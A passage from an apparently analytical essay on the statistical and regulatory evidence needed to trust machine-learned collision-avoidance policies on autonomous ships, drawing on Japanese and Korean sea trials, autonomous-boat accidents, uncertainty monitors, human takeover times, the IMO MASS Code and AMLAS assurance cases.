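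The *Suzaku* avoided 107 vessels and hazardous objects on its outbound trip, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Targeting 2025 for Fully Autonomous Navigation* (2022). If each counts as an independent trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a collision is about 3/107, or 2.8%, per encounter. The outbound trip therefore can't rule out a system that would average three collisions per trip.

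Nobody thinks the *Suzaku* was that dangerous, but the evidence for its safety has to come from something other than its count of collision-free manoeuvres. If a coastal ship made 1,000 avoiding manoeuvres a year, a rate of one collision per 500 ship-years would mean one per 500,000 manoeuvres. Showing that a ship was at least that safe would take 1.5 million manoeuvres without a collision, or about 14,000 trips like the *Suzaku*'s.

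Riviera's *The incident-free, 790-km autonomous voyage set sail from Tokyo Bay* reports the programme director's suggestion that the system avoided 400 to 500 ships. Counting these as 500 independent trials would lower the limit to 0.6%. But a ship that would have passed safely anyway doesn't test collision avoidance. The encounters were also less varied than 500 independent ones, because they all involved the same autonomous ship over a few days.

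The crew sometimes switched to manual control, leaving the autonomous system in use for 97.4% of the outbound trip and 99.7% of the return. Riviera reports that the whole voyage took 40 hours. If each leg took half of that and the percentages refer to time, people steered for about half an hour on the way out and less than four minutes on the way back. The ships in the six-mile crossing take 23 minutes to reach their closest point, so the half hour of manual control could have included the most difficult encounter of the trip.

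The foundation does not say how many takeovers there were or why they happened. They may have been harmless. But if the system was about to cause a collision in three of them, there were three failures in 110 encounters, and the limit rises from 2.8% to 7.75/110, or 7%.

The consortium that built the system also ran the trial, but Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026) explains that the programme chose Tokyo Bay for its heavy traffic. The system did have an advantage, because Orca AI, which supplied the camera system, had trained its algorithms on a year of data from the *Suzaku* itself.

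That training taught the system to detect and classify objects and estimate their distance. Riviera does not describe the system learning to choose manoeuvres. The trial therefore provides evidence about learned perception, but little about whether a policy can learn situational judgement.

Satoru Kuwahara, who directed the trial, told the foundation that he never called it a "success". He wanted it to identify problems, and it did. The ship temporarily lost its connection to shore, even though the system could switch between satellite and mobile networks. Looking for problems is a sensible use of a short trial, because a fault with a 10% chance of appearing in any hour has a 98.5% chance of appearing at least once in 40 hours, although a fault that appears once in ten years will almost certainly not show up.

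Other Japanese trials covered long distances but provide little evidence about encounters with other ships. In September 2019, the car carrier *Iris Leader* sailed from Xinsha in China to Nagoya and then to Yokohama, using a navigation system day and night. NYK (2019) reports that the crew performed their usual duties throughout. The Nippon Foundation (2022) reports that the container ship *Mikage* sailed 270 kilometres from Tsuruga to Sakaiminato in January 2022. Mynavi News reports another voyage that winter, of about 750 kilometres from Tomakomai to Oarai, which took more than 18 hours.

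### Four ships in commercial service

The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that four MEGURI2040 ships had passed government inspection by the end of March 2026. The foundation classes them as Level 4, a term borrowed from cars for a system that can operate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The last column of the table comes from *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison that Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) published before the ships entered service. A planner is the software that works out a route to avoid collisions and groundings.

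| Ship | Route | Passed inspection | Makers of the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto*, passenger ferry | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima | December 2025 | Mitsubishi Shipbuilding, Mitsui E&S Shipbuilding and Japan Marine Science |
| *Genbu*, container ship | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 | Japan Marine Science and Furuno |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, vehicle and cargo ship | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 | Japan Radio |
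| *Mikage*, container ship | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 | Mitsui E&S Shipbuilding and Furuno |

From these dates to early October 2026, the four ships could have accumulated at most about 2.6 ship-years. Even if none of them has had a collision, the upper limit on their collision rate is 3/2.6, or about 1.15 per ship-year. That is one collision every ten months for each ship, and more than 500 times the illustrative rate for conventional ships.

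Adding the four together also overstates the evidence, because they don't all use the same planner and they sail in very different conditions. The Nippon Foundation (2026) notes that the *Hokuren Maru No. 2* has to deal with thick fog and many fishing boats. A year without trouble on the ferry route in the Seto Inland Sea would not show that Japan Radio's planner can handle either.

People still do much of the work that requires judgement. In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), Kuwahara explains that the design keeps people on board and lets them intervene when heavy traffic makes a collision much more likely, or when the system becomes less stable. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that people may handle the encounters that would reveal most about the system's judgement.

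In MLIT's comparison, people on all four ships still identify the lights, shapes and light signals of other vessels, and listen for sound signals and radio calls. On the ferry, people also do the job that cameras do on the other ships. According to Science Japan, the ferry's operator intends to make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew know the system better, so some of the ferry's time in service may contain little autonomous navigation.

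NYK says that a related system, which it planned to install on a car carrier, uses AI for image recognition, but it does not indicate that the planner learned its manoeuvres from data. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association (JSTRA) explains that the Japanese inspection does test the planners directly, using simulated encounters that experts review.

The voyages could still produce useful data. MLIT's *MEGURIの４隻の実証運航で検証する事項*, a draft list of what the ships should record, includes courses and speeds, traffic, visibility, responses to alarms and what the crew were doing. The ministry proposes to use these data and the watchkeepers' comments to find out whether the ship could sail without difficulty and how the crew's workload changed. To assess judgement, it would also need to know how often an officer overruled the planner, in what kind of encounter, and what would probably have happened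 if the officer had not intervened.

### Longer voyages and shorter demonstrations

Korean companies have tested autonomous navigation on much longer routes. MarineLink describes several voyages between Singapore and Brazil by a 325,000-ton ore carrier with HiNAS Control, an Avikus system that adjusts course and speed automatically. MarineLink calls the system AI-based but does not say whether it learned how to avoid other ships.

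The Korean Register, which inspects ships and sets technical standards, certified the method used to measure how much fuel these voyages saved. Fuel use is much easier to measure than safety, because a ship burns fuel every hour and each voyage produces a usable figure. The length of an ocean crossing is weak evidence of judgement, because a long crossing may involve few difficult encounters. The *Suzaku*, by contrast, avoided 107 vessels and objects on a single coastal leg.

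A demonstration near Long Beach, California, lasted only about three and a half hours. The Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril used a 368-ton former US Navy support vessel, and navy officials from both countries took part. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that the trial included changes of mission, operations with several vessels and responses to system failures. Causing failures deliberately makes sense because waiting for one could take years. But even if nothing went wrong, the running time alone could not rule out a rate of almost one unplanned failure per hour.

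### What went wrong in the accidents

In July 2025, two of the US Navy's autonomous boats collided during a test off California. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit its side and went over its deck. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water, though he survived. BNN Bloomberg's *The U.S. Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error. The causes included poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software.

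The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) gives a more specific cause for the towing accident. Someone mistakenly sent a command that started the engine, so the machine's judgement had little to do with it. The cause of the July collision is less clear. Software explains why one boat stopped, but neither article explains why the other failed to avoid it. The second boat may not have detected the first, may have detected it and chosen badly, or may have received the wrong command. These causes would require very different repairs.

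In August 2024, a motorboat travelling at about 20 knots on Lake Erie ran into a 16-foot unmanned research vessel that was holding its position. The motorboat's driver had minor injuries. A pilot was supervising the research vessel remotely from home, with its navigation cameras switched off. The vessel's operators were mainly at fault. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the vessel was very hard to see, had no proper look-out and was operating where pleasure boats often passed, a risk the operators had not adequately assessed.

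Testing a policy in a simulator would probably not have revealed the mistaken engine command or the switched-off cameras. Time at sea tests the software, the communications and the people together, and a collision counts towards the accident rate whichever of them caused it. So the rate can't show how good the machine's judgement is until investigators have worked out the cause of each accident.

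### Getting more evidence from each voyage

Because collisions are rare, operators can count near misses instead. Suppose conventional ships have 100 near misses for every serious collision, or one per five ship-years at the illustrative rate. An autonomous fleet could then show that its near-miss rate is no higher with 15 ship-years free of near misses, instead of the 1,500 free of serious collisions needed to show the same for collisions.

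The operators first have to define a near miss. Passing half a mile from another ship might be alarming in open water but normal in a strait, and AIS records will miss a close pass with a yacht that isn't broadcasting. It is also unclear whether near misses predict a machine's collisions as well as they predict a human's. An officer who routinely leaves too little room will have many near misses before a collision. A learned system might stay a mile away from every ship it detects, and so have few near misses before it runs into one it doesn't detect.

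Crew takeovers are also frequent enough to count, and each one points to an encounter worth investigating. But the number depends on the officer as well as the system. In the Norwegian experiment, the officers all saw the same plans but differed widely in how often they intervened. A falling rate could mean that the system has improved, that the crew have become complacent, or that the ship has moved to quieter waters. After a takeover, engineers can simulate what would have happened without it, but they have to assume how the other ships would have moved.

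The safest option is to run the system alongside a human crew without giving it control. It receives the same data as it would if it were steering and records what it would do, while the officer steers without seeing its proposals. Five hundred ships could collect 1,500 ship-years of these records in three years.

A trial in Tokyo Bay came close to this. According to MLIT, the system made more than 3,000 proposals for avoiding other vessels in about three months, and the crew evaluated it. If experts had reviewed 3,000 proposals and found none dangerous, the upper limit on dangerous proposals would be 0.1%, or about one a month at that rate. MLIT's summary does not include the number of proposals the crew considered acceptable. Because the system was advising the crew, its proposals could have influenced their actions, so agreement between crew and system is less informative than it would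 be in a silent trial.

Silent running has a more basic weakness, because the system never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. Suppose the officer in the six-mile crossing turns 60 degrees at once, while the silent system would have held its course. The officer's turn resolves the encounter, so nobody finds out whether the system would have turned a few minutes later, too late or not at all. A policy whose small errors would compound over a voyage can look good in this kind of trial, since the officer keeps returning the ship to a sensible position. Disagreements between the system and the officer are also hard to score, because the captains who review them may disagree with each other.

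### When the system changes

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system. If developers update the software after 1,000 collision-free ship-years, those years are evidence about the old version, and strictly speaking the count restarts at zero. A company that updated its ships every three months would need 6,000 ships to collect 1,500 ship-years between updates.

Discarding all the earlier evidence after a software update is too strict if the update only changes the colour of a display, but it is more reasonable if the developers have retrained a policy. Retraining a policy to improve its behaviour around trawlers adjusts weights throughout the network, which may also change how it treats ferries. Waymo's mileage raises the same question of whether earlier evidence still applies, to the extent that its software changed while the cars were accumulating the miles.

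Developers can replay recorded encounters through the old and new versions and compare their decisions, and a large archive from silent running would help with this. But even if the new version made the same choice in 3,000 recorded encounters, by the rule of three it could still choose differently in up to 0.1% of similar encounters. For a ship that makes 1,000 avoiding manoeuvres a year, that is up to one changed decision a year, and the replay wouldn't show whether the change was an improvement. To apply a claim about one collision in 500,000 manoeuvres to the new version, the developers would also need to understand what the update changed and why it couldn't affect anything else.

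A record of safe voyages can become weaker evidence when the crew is reduced, even if the software stays the same. Coastal cargo ships of 749 gross tons or more normally have six people for the navigational watch, two at a time. Kuwahara suggests that the autonomous system could replace one of the two, reducing the total to three. If a ship had sailed safely for years with the system and two people on watch, part of the credit would belong to the second person, who might have noticed what the system and the other officer both missed.

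## Does the system recognise a situation it was not trained for?

Rule 2 of the COLREGs requires any precaution that the "special circumstances of the case" call for. It doesn't list those circumstances, and no training set could contain them all. An officer can often tell when a situation is strange, and can slow down or call the captain. A learned policy's action doesn't show whether the policy was trained on anything similar.

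Suppose a tug is pulling a barge on a barely visible 600-metre line. A program that tracks the tug and the barge as two separate ships will find a wide gap between them. A course through the middle stays 300 metres from both and runs over the line. A blue-and-white flag on a small boat or buoy means a diver is in the water, so a distance that would be safe for passing an ordinary buoy may be far too small. A ship may need to keep well clear of a vessel on fire, or approach it to rescue the crew. If someone interferes with satellite navigation, a ship's AIS can report a position a mile from where the ship is.

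*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical faults that engineers can foresee, such as forged satellite positions, from situations that are ambiguous, varied or rare in the data. Engineers can plan for a false AIS position by comparing it with radar. A diver's flag is harder to handle because the right action depends on what the flag means, so a system can detect every object correctly and still miss the danger.

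### Confident and wrong

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several copies of a policy from different random starting points and compare the actions they propose. If five copies all propose a turn of about 60 degrees to starboard, the system makes the turn. If two propose turning to starboard, two propose turning to port and one proposes holding course, the system calls for help.

Suppose each copy misreads one unusual scene in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all five would misread only one such scene in 100,000. But copies trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps. If none has trained on a tow, all five may agree on steering between the tug and the barge. They would also agree about a ship with a false AIS position, because all five would receive that position. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang,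 Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that such measures describe the learned policy and do not directly assess the position estimates it receives.

A system can also measure how far a situation lies from its training data. Christensen and colleagues tried this with camera images. A general-purpose AI model describes each image in one sentence, and a second program converts the sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor then calculates

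score = 1 − similarity to the most similar of 1,000 ordinary scenes

The monitor raises an alert if the score exceeds 0.2375, a limit the researchers chose so that about 95% of ordinary scenes would pass. In a small test, it flagged all ten unusual scenes, which the researchers had made by adding things such as ice sheets or a burning dock to ordinary images. It also flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary scenes.

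Ten detections out of ten are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%. False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. The monitor checks an image every one or two seconds, so a 4% false-alarm rate would produce one every 25 to 50 seconds if they were evenly spread. They would probably come in bursts, because consecutive images look alike, but an operator would still soon stop taking them seriously. The monitor also depends entirely on the sentence. If the AI model mistakes a diver's flag for an ordinary buoy, the sentence will describe an ordinary harbour and the score will stay low.

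A policy can also report its confidence as a percentage, which engineers check for calibration. A policy is calibrated if it is right in 99% of the cases where it reports 99% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Suppose a policy reports 99% confidence in 1,000 test encounters and handles 990 of them correctly. It is perfectly calibrated on that test. But if the ten failures are the only ten encounters with a tow, the policy is wrong about every tow while reporting 99% confidence. Calibration is an average over all the test cases, so it reveals little about rare situations.

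Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Radar is a good check on AIS because a false broadcast doesn't change where the ship appears on radar. Adding another copy of the same policy would help much less.

### How much sensing error can a system tolerate?

Most sensing errors are less dramatic than a forged position. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) measured how ordinary errors affect a collision-avoidance system. They wanted to determine how accurate a ship's sensors must be for it to behave as safely as required.

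A simulated ferry met one other ship, either head-on or crossing. The ferry's planner was conventional software, not a learned policy. Each run added random errors to the other ship's measured position, and each encounter was run 1,000 times at each error level. The error level is the standard deviation of the errors, which is their typical size.

In the crossing, the average passing distance fell from 358 metres without errors to about 330 metres once the standard deviation of the errors reached 8 metres. In the head-on encounter, it fell only from 374 to about 365 metres, even when the standard deviation exceeded 15 metres. The ferry also changed course more often as the errors grew. Even with perfect information, it averaged about seven changes of more than 10 degrees in the crossing, which the researchers attribute to a weakness in the planner. The extra turns may matter more than the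 lost 28 metres, because an officer on the other ship has to work out what the ferry is doing.

The same error can be much more serious where there is less room. Among anchored ships, errors of 10 metres were enough to make Pham and colleagues' safety check useless. Løvoll and colleagues also find that how much error is tolerable depends on the encounter. Their main results are averages, though, and a collision would come from one of the worst runs. The errors they tested were random, so a program that tracks the other ship can smooth out some of them, but it can't do this for a constant error, such as an AIS position that is always a mile too far east.

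Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when sensors become less accurate than the system is set up for. Their policy receives its information through a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts each ship's position, corrects the prediction with each new measurement, and estimates the likely size of the remaining error. For three seconds in each test, the researchers made the typical measurement error ten times larger and supplied readings two seconds old. They left the filter set for normal accuracy.

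Their remedy is to compare the error that the filter calculates with the error that recent measurements imply:

trust = 1 / (1 + difference between the two errors)

Trust is 1 when the errors agree and falls to 0.25 when they differ by 3. During training, low-trust experiences have less influence on the part of the program that estimates how good a situation is.

They trained five copies of each learned policy and tested every copy in 800 scenarios with three to six other vessels.

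| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 33.6% | 61.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 79.7% | 20.2% |
| Learning that allows for noisy rewards | 86.1% | 13.7% |
| Learning weighted by trust | 91.4% | 8.5% |

Weighting by trust clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning, but its lead over the policy in the third row could be due to chance. A collision in 8.5% of runs would be intolerable for a ship, although the scenarios were very crowded, with two-metre craft in a square 32 metres wide. The other craft kept a constant course and speed.

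The researchers also built a safety layer that keeps the craft farther from another vessel when that vessel's position is less certain. In tests with up to ten other vessels, which may not have included the faulty readings, the layer raised the success rate from 83.6% to 93.6%. Compliance with the head-on and give-way rules rose only from 49% to 52%, so the layer did more to prevent collisions than to make the craft behave as officers on other vessels would expect.

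The trust calculation can detect noisy or late readings because they don't fit the filter's predictions. A forged AIS track that moved smoothly would probably fit those predictions well, so the trust would stay close to 1.

### Asking a model that knows what a diver's flag means

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. General-purpose versions are trained on a huge range of material from the internet, so they may be able to explain what a diver's flag means even if nobody included the flag in a maritime training set.

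Christensen and colleagues used such models to choose a cautious manoeuvre between an alert and the moment when a person takes over. Their system works like this:

1. A program finds the water in an image from the boat's forward camera and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of everything else.
2. The model receives the image with the paths numbered. It describes the hazard and its implications in a few words, then chooses a path or the option of holding position.
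3. The boat follows the path at one knot until the operator takes control. If the model fails to answer properly, the boat holds its position.

The researchers tested this on 40 scenes from a sheltered Norwegian harbour, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used an AI image editor to add the fires and the signs. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it. The raters also picked the best option, and up to three could count as best if opinion was divided. The table compares two fixed rules with three models, using the majority of three answers from each model.

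| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning setting | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 43% | 6 s |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |

The best model made a choice that most people would accept in 27 of the 40 scenes, against 20 for always going to starboard. With so few scenes, some of that lead could be due to chance. The researchers also selected this model from about 20 combinations of model and setting based on results from the same scenes, which probably inflates its score.

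The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1 for identifying the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, and one that answered in under six seconds scored 0.83. Another language model scored the answers by comparing each with a short human description. The models had the most trouble with small, unfamiliar objects. Across all the models, 64% of answers about the diver's flag fell into the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 1% of those about fires. Some of the poor answers sounded sensible because they recommended slowing down or keeping clear, even though the model had missed the flag.

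In the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the model's chosen path for one minute. On average, it took the boat 3.5 metres further from the fire, while holding course took it 4.3 metres closer. In the worst case, the model's choice took the boat 0.9 metres closer, and holding position would have avoided this. These differences are small at one knot, but the average movement away from the fire is encouraging because nobody had programmed the boat to avoid fires.

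Every scene contained a hazard, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would see danger in an ordinary harbour. It also leaves out night, glare, rain, and hazards beside or behind the boat. The raters judged the same single image as the model, so they could have missed the same things. The 2026 review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* describes other early experiments, including one in simulation and one that adds human feedback and a memory of earlier navigation. The review concludes that existing methods for understanding scenes, particularly those using vision-language models, are still insufficient.

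Christensen and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may well recognise more flags. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that general models have also become better at working out what to do. The delay hardly matters in a six-mile crossing, but it could still be too long in a harbour, because a ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 100 metres in 16 seconds.

### Calling a human

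Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, argue that nobody can guarantee how a learned system will perform in every situation. They propose that it act only when the risk and its own uncertainty are low, and otherwise hand over to a person. The automation has to alert the operator in time, since nobody can stay ready to take over immediately while it handles the ship for hours. Murray and colleagues think fixed rules are probably the best way to trigger the alert. A rule that alerts the operator whenever three ships converge would do so even if the learned system was confident, but it would miss hazards it wasn't written for, such as a diver marked by a flag.

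The proposal reduces the number of situations the machine must handle but makes safety depend on the alert. In an invented example, a ship has 1,000 encounters a year, ten of them unfamiliar. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and raises false alarms in 4% of the familiar ones. The operator receives about 49 alerts, about 40 of them false. The ship handles the tenth unfamiliar encounter by itself, without any warning. A lower alert threshold might catch it but would also produce more false alarms.

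People also need time to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels, which suggests that a takeover can last more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. They also cite a survey about merchant ships in which the estimates were in minutes, because the officer may have to reach the controls and then work out what is happening. Another study found that operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and that whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond made a real difference. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* finds that unsafe operator actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

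Christensen and colleagues tried handovers on the water with a five-metre boat and a diver's flag. Five people took control from a station on shore, and all brought the boat safely to a dock. The test was mild because the boat was moving at one knot and the researchers triggered the alert by hand. Three of the five had never driven a boat, so the result is a poor guide to how officers would perform. The participants often overlooked the display showing how long ago the alert had started, and found the model's explanation too long to read while deciding what to do.

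The six-mile crossing leaves the operator much more time, but not all 23 minutes are usable, because a later turn gains less room. The table gives the closest point of approach (CPA) if the operator needs five minutes after the alert to understand the situation and turn the ship 60 degrees to starboard, and the ship holds its course until the turn. The last column shows the result if the ship instead starts slowing at the alert and comes steadily to a stop over ten minutes, travelling one more mile. The other ship holds its course and speed throughout.

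| Alert after | Distance between ships at the alert | CPA if the operator turns five minutes later | CPA if the ship starts stopping at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 6.0 miles | 2.15 miles | 3.24 miles |
| 6 minutes | 4.4 miles | 1.28 miles | 2.04 miles |
| 12 minutes | 2.9 miles | 0.41 miles | 0.84 miles |
| 17 minutes | 1.6 miles | 0.31 miles | 0.13 miles |

If the alert comes at the start, the operator can still pass more than 2 miles clear. If it comes after 12 minutes, the operator's turn leaves less room than the 0.54 miles there would have been if own ship had held its course. An alert that depends on the policy's uncertainty could easily come that late, because the situation may not look unusual until the ships are close. The tow, for example, might look like two ordinary ships until the tug's lights can be identified.

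An operator who supervises ten ships may also receive several alerts at once, because fog, satellite interference and software faults can each affect many ships together. An operator who copes easily with the average number of alerts could still be overwhelmed during such an event.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A self-driving car can often pull over and wait for help. In the crossing, stopping early would also work well, because it leaves more room than waiting for the operator. But if the alert comes after 17 minutes, own ship is about to pass half a mile ahead of the other ship. Stopping at that point would bring own ship to rest almost on the other ship's track, and the two would pass about 240 metres apart.

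Christensen and colleagues also warn that stopping is sometimes impossible and can increase the danger. A rudder needs water flowing past it, so a conventional ship becomes harder to steer as it slows. Wind and current can then carry it towards shallow water or another vessel. In a narrow channel, the ship may block traffic behind it. Unless it has anchored, it is still under way according to the COLREGs, so stopping doesn't release it from its duty to keep clear of others.

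The boat has four thrusters that can hold it in place, an advantage few cargo ships have. Even so, the raters found holding position acceptable in only 45% of the scenes.

A ship therefore needs more than one fallback. Engineers could choose one in advance for each part of a voyage, such as stopping in open water and continuing slowly along the starboard side of a channel. This would also help if the ship lost its link to the shore, as the *Suzaku* did for a time. But the alert may have sounded because the usual plan was wrong. If the unfamiliar object in the channel is a diver's flag, continuing slowly along the planned track could take the ship over the diver.

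## What evidence would justify letting a learned system act on its own judgement?

The IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, on 22 May 2026. It took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) requires the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" and makes a human master responsible for the ship at all times, but it does not specify how much evidence would show that a ship is that safe.

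### What approval requires in late 2026

A company that wants approval describes what the ship will do and where, assesses the risks, and agrees the evaluation criteria with the flag state (the country where the ship is registered). It also submits a plan for verification and validation, which should cover high-risk functions, unexpected inputs, faults and fallbacks. Simulation can be part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests. The flag state can issue a provisional certificate for those tests, limited to a stated area and period.

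Every ship needs an operational envelope, which sets out the waters, traffic, weather and ship conditions in which it can operate safely. One example in the Code is a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles. Each autonomous function also has an operational design domain, the range of conditions it was designed for, and should be able to detect whether it is inside that range. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the company defined in advance. Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships and sets technical standards for them, describes the envelope as the design domain plus the division of work between people and automation.

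The Code has no rules specific to machine learning, so a learned policy and a programmed planner face the same requirement to have a means of avoiding collisions in accordance with the COLREGs. Decisions to change course or speed should be "timely", but the Code gives no number for this.

Its chapter on software could still cause difficulty for learned policies, because under it software should be explainable for all decision-making processes. A strict reading would exclude most neural networks, since nobody can fully explain a particular turn from the numbers inside the network. But the chapter links explainability to an appropriate understanding among relevant staff and to auditable methods and data sources, which a well-documented training process might provide, so a flag state could also defend a looser reading that allows learned policies.

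The rules on retraining are also open to interpretation. A ship needs an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect "compatibility, security and stability". A retrained policy could remain compatible, secure and stable but turn two minutes later than the old one. The company should re-evaluate its description of the ship's operations after a software change, but the flag state may decide how much of the risk assessment to repeat.

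The crew or remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over, with "ample time" to do so, a phrase that Rule 8 of the COLREGs also leaves undefined. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that this human oversight seems to contradict the Code's definition of "autonomous", which refers to control without human intervention. The two are compatible if a learned policy chooses and carries out manoeuvres without human approval while a person remains able to stop it. Testing is needed to establish whether that person would notice a problem in time.

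The US Coast Guard issued separate guidance in June 2026, which does not implement the MASS Code. According to National Law Review (2026), operators of unmanned vessels should explain in a statement how they will comply with the COLREGs, especially on look-out, manoeuvrability, navigation and lighting. For vessels subject to inspection, a local inspection officer makes the final decision after a recommendation from headquarters, and cannot approve a crew below the legal minimum. A compliance statement describes how a system should behave, so a learned policy would also need test results showing that it behaves that way.

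Flag states can delegate certification to classification societies such as DNV and Lloyd's Register. Some of the societies' guidance addresses machine learning, including a note from the French society Bureau Veritas (2025) that covers data collection, model evaluation, validation, human oversight, and the reassessment of risk and bias.

IMO (2026) plans to start developing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, an experience-building phase is supposed to collect data from ships that use the voluntary code. The framework for this phase did not yet exist in early October 2026, and the IMO's safety committee was due to work on it in December. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) reports that the mandatory code does not have to wait for the phase to finish and that the committee may have to reconsider the 2032 date. The timetable has slipped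 before, as IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies, describes an earlier plan to adopt the voluntary code one session sooner.

The value of the phase will depend on the data that operators submit. Records of every takeover, the traffic at the time, and the number of encounters that needed no takeover would provide far more evidence by 2028 than records of the few serious accidents.

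### When is a ship as safe as a conventional one?

Testing the Code's standard requires choosing which conventional ships to compare against. An autonomous fleet could be as safe as the average conventional ship and still be much more dangerous than a well-run ship on the same route. The word "expected" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to the accident rate of conventional ships or to the rules they follow. Under the second reading, an autonomous ship could meet the standard without anyone estimating its accident rate.

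Whether uncrewed ships appear safer also depends on which outcome is measured. In an invented example, 100 serious collisions involving conventional cargo ships kill 20 people, ten on the cargo ships and ten on other vessels. If uncrewed cargo ships collided one and a half times as often, their 150 collisions would kill 15 people, all on other vessels. A regulator who counted total deaths would call the uncrewed ships safer because deaths fell by a quarter, even though the risk to people on other vessels rose by half.

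An average can also obscure a serious weakness. Because a learned policy is not affected by fatigue, it might prevent many collisions at night, yet still steer between a tug and the barge it is towing. Its overall record could be better than that of conventional ships even if it were much more dangerous to tows.

The Code refers to several risk assessment methods, including RBAT, which a 2023 EU draft submission proposed for assessing safety levels and their equivalence. Such a method can organise the comparison, but people still have to choose what to compare. Because each flag state agrees its own criteria, the same policy could pass in one country and fail in another. A ship's certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state has to satisfy itself that the ship complies. This discourages companies from looking for the most lenient country, but it doesn't create a common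 standard.

A testable safety claim would specify the comparison ships, the outcomes, the operating conditions and the level of confidence. For example, a company could claim with 95% confidence that its ship's yearly rate of serious collisions will be no higher than that of cargo ships of similar size on the same route, and that it will cause no more deaths on other vessels. Proving this from voyages alone could take more than a thousand ship-years, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources.

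### Assurance cases and AMLAS

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim, such as "this ship avoids collisions as safely as similar ships on this route", into smaller claims that engineers can test, and states the assumptions that connect them. A reviewer who doubts the simulator used for testing can see which claims depend on it.

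In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published on 7 October 2026 by IMarEST, an institute for marine engineers and scientists, Liam Talbot wants engineers to be able to trace each requirement in the MASS Code to the functions that satisfy it, the evidence, and the people who provide and accept that evidence. He asks how a ship would detect that it was approaching the limits of its design domain, and what would show that its fallback was safe.

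AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, helps engineers build the part of the case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, which for a collision-avoidance policy would work roughly as follows:

1. *Scope.* Engineers describe the policy's task and the safety requirements that the ship as a whole places on it.
2. *Requirements.* They turn these into requirements that they can test on the policy, such as a minimum passing distance despite a given sensor error.
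3. *Data.* They justify why the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep some of them for later tests.
4. *Learning.* They train the policy and record why they chose this type of model and these settings.
5. *Verification.* People who did not train the policy test it on situations that the developers have not seen.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the policy as part of the ship and monitor it in use.

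These stages fit imitation learning most easily. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no fixed data set, so the third stage has to cover the simulator, the simulated traffic and the reward. The SCSC, a British club for specialists in safety-critical systems, made a related change to its own assurance objectives, which it maps onto AMLAS. After adding material on reinforcement learning, the club reworded an objective that had referred to "training, test and verification data". The new wording requires a system to tolerate inputs during use that are inconsistent with its "training inputs".

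The company seeking approval usually writes the assurance case, which is a weakness. If its policy scores 92%, the company can decide afterwards that 90% is enough. The company and the flag state therefore need to agree before the tests on each pass criterion and on the results that would prove the claim wrong.

### An evidence file for a coastal cargo ship

Suppose a 100-metre cargo ship sails at 12 knots between two neighbouring countries. A learned policy chooses its course and speed in open water, and a conventional autopilot carries out the manoeuvres. The officer on duty can do other work but has to respond to alerts. The envelope has these limits:

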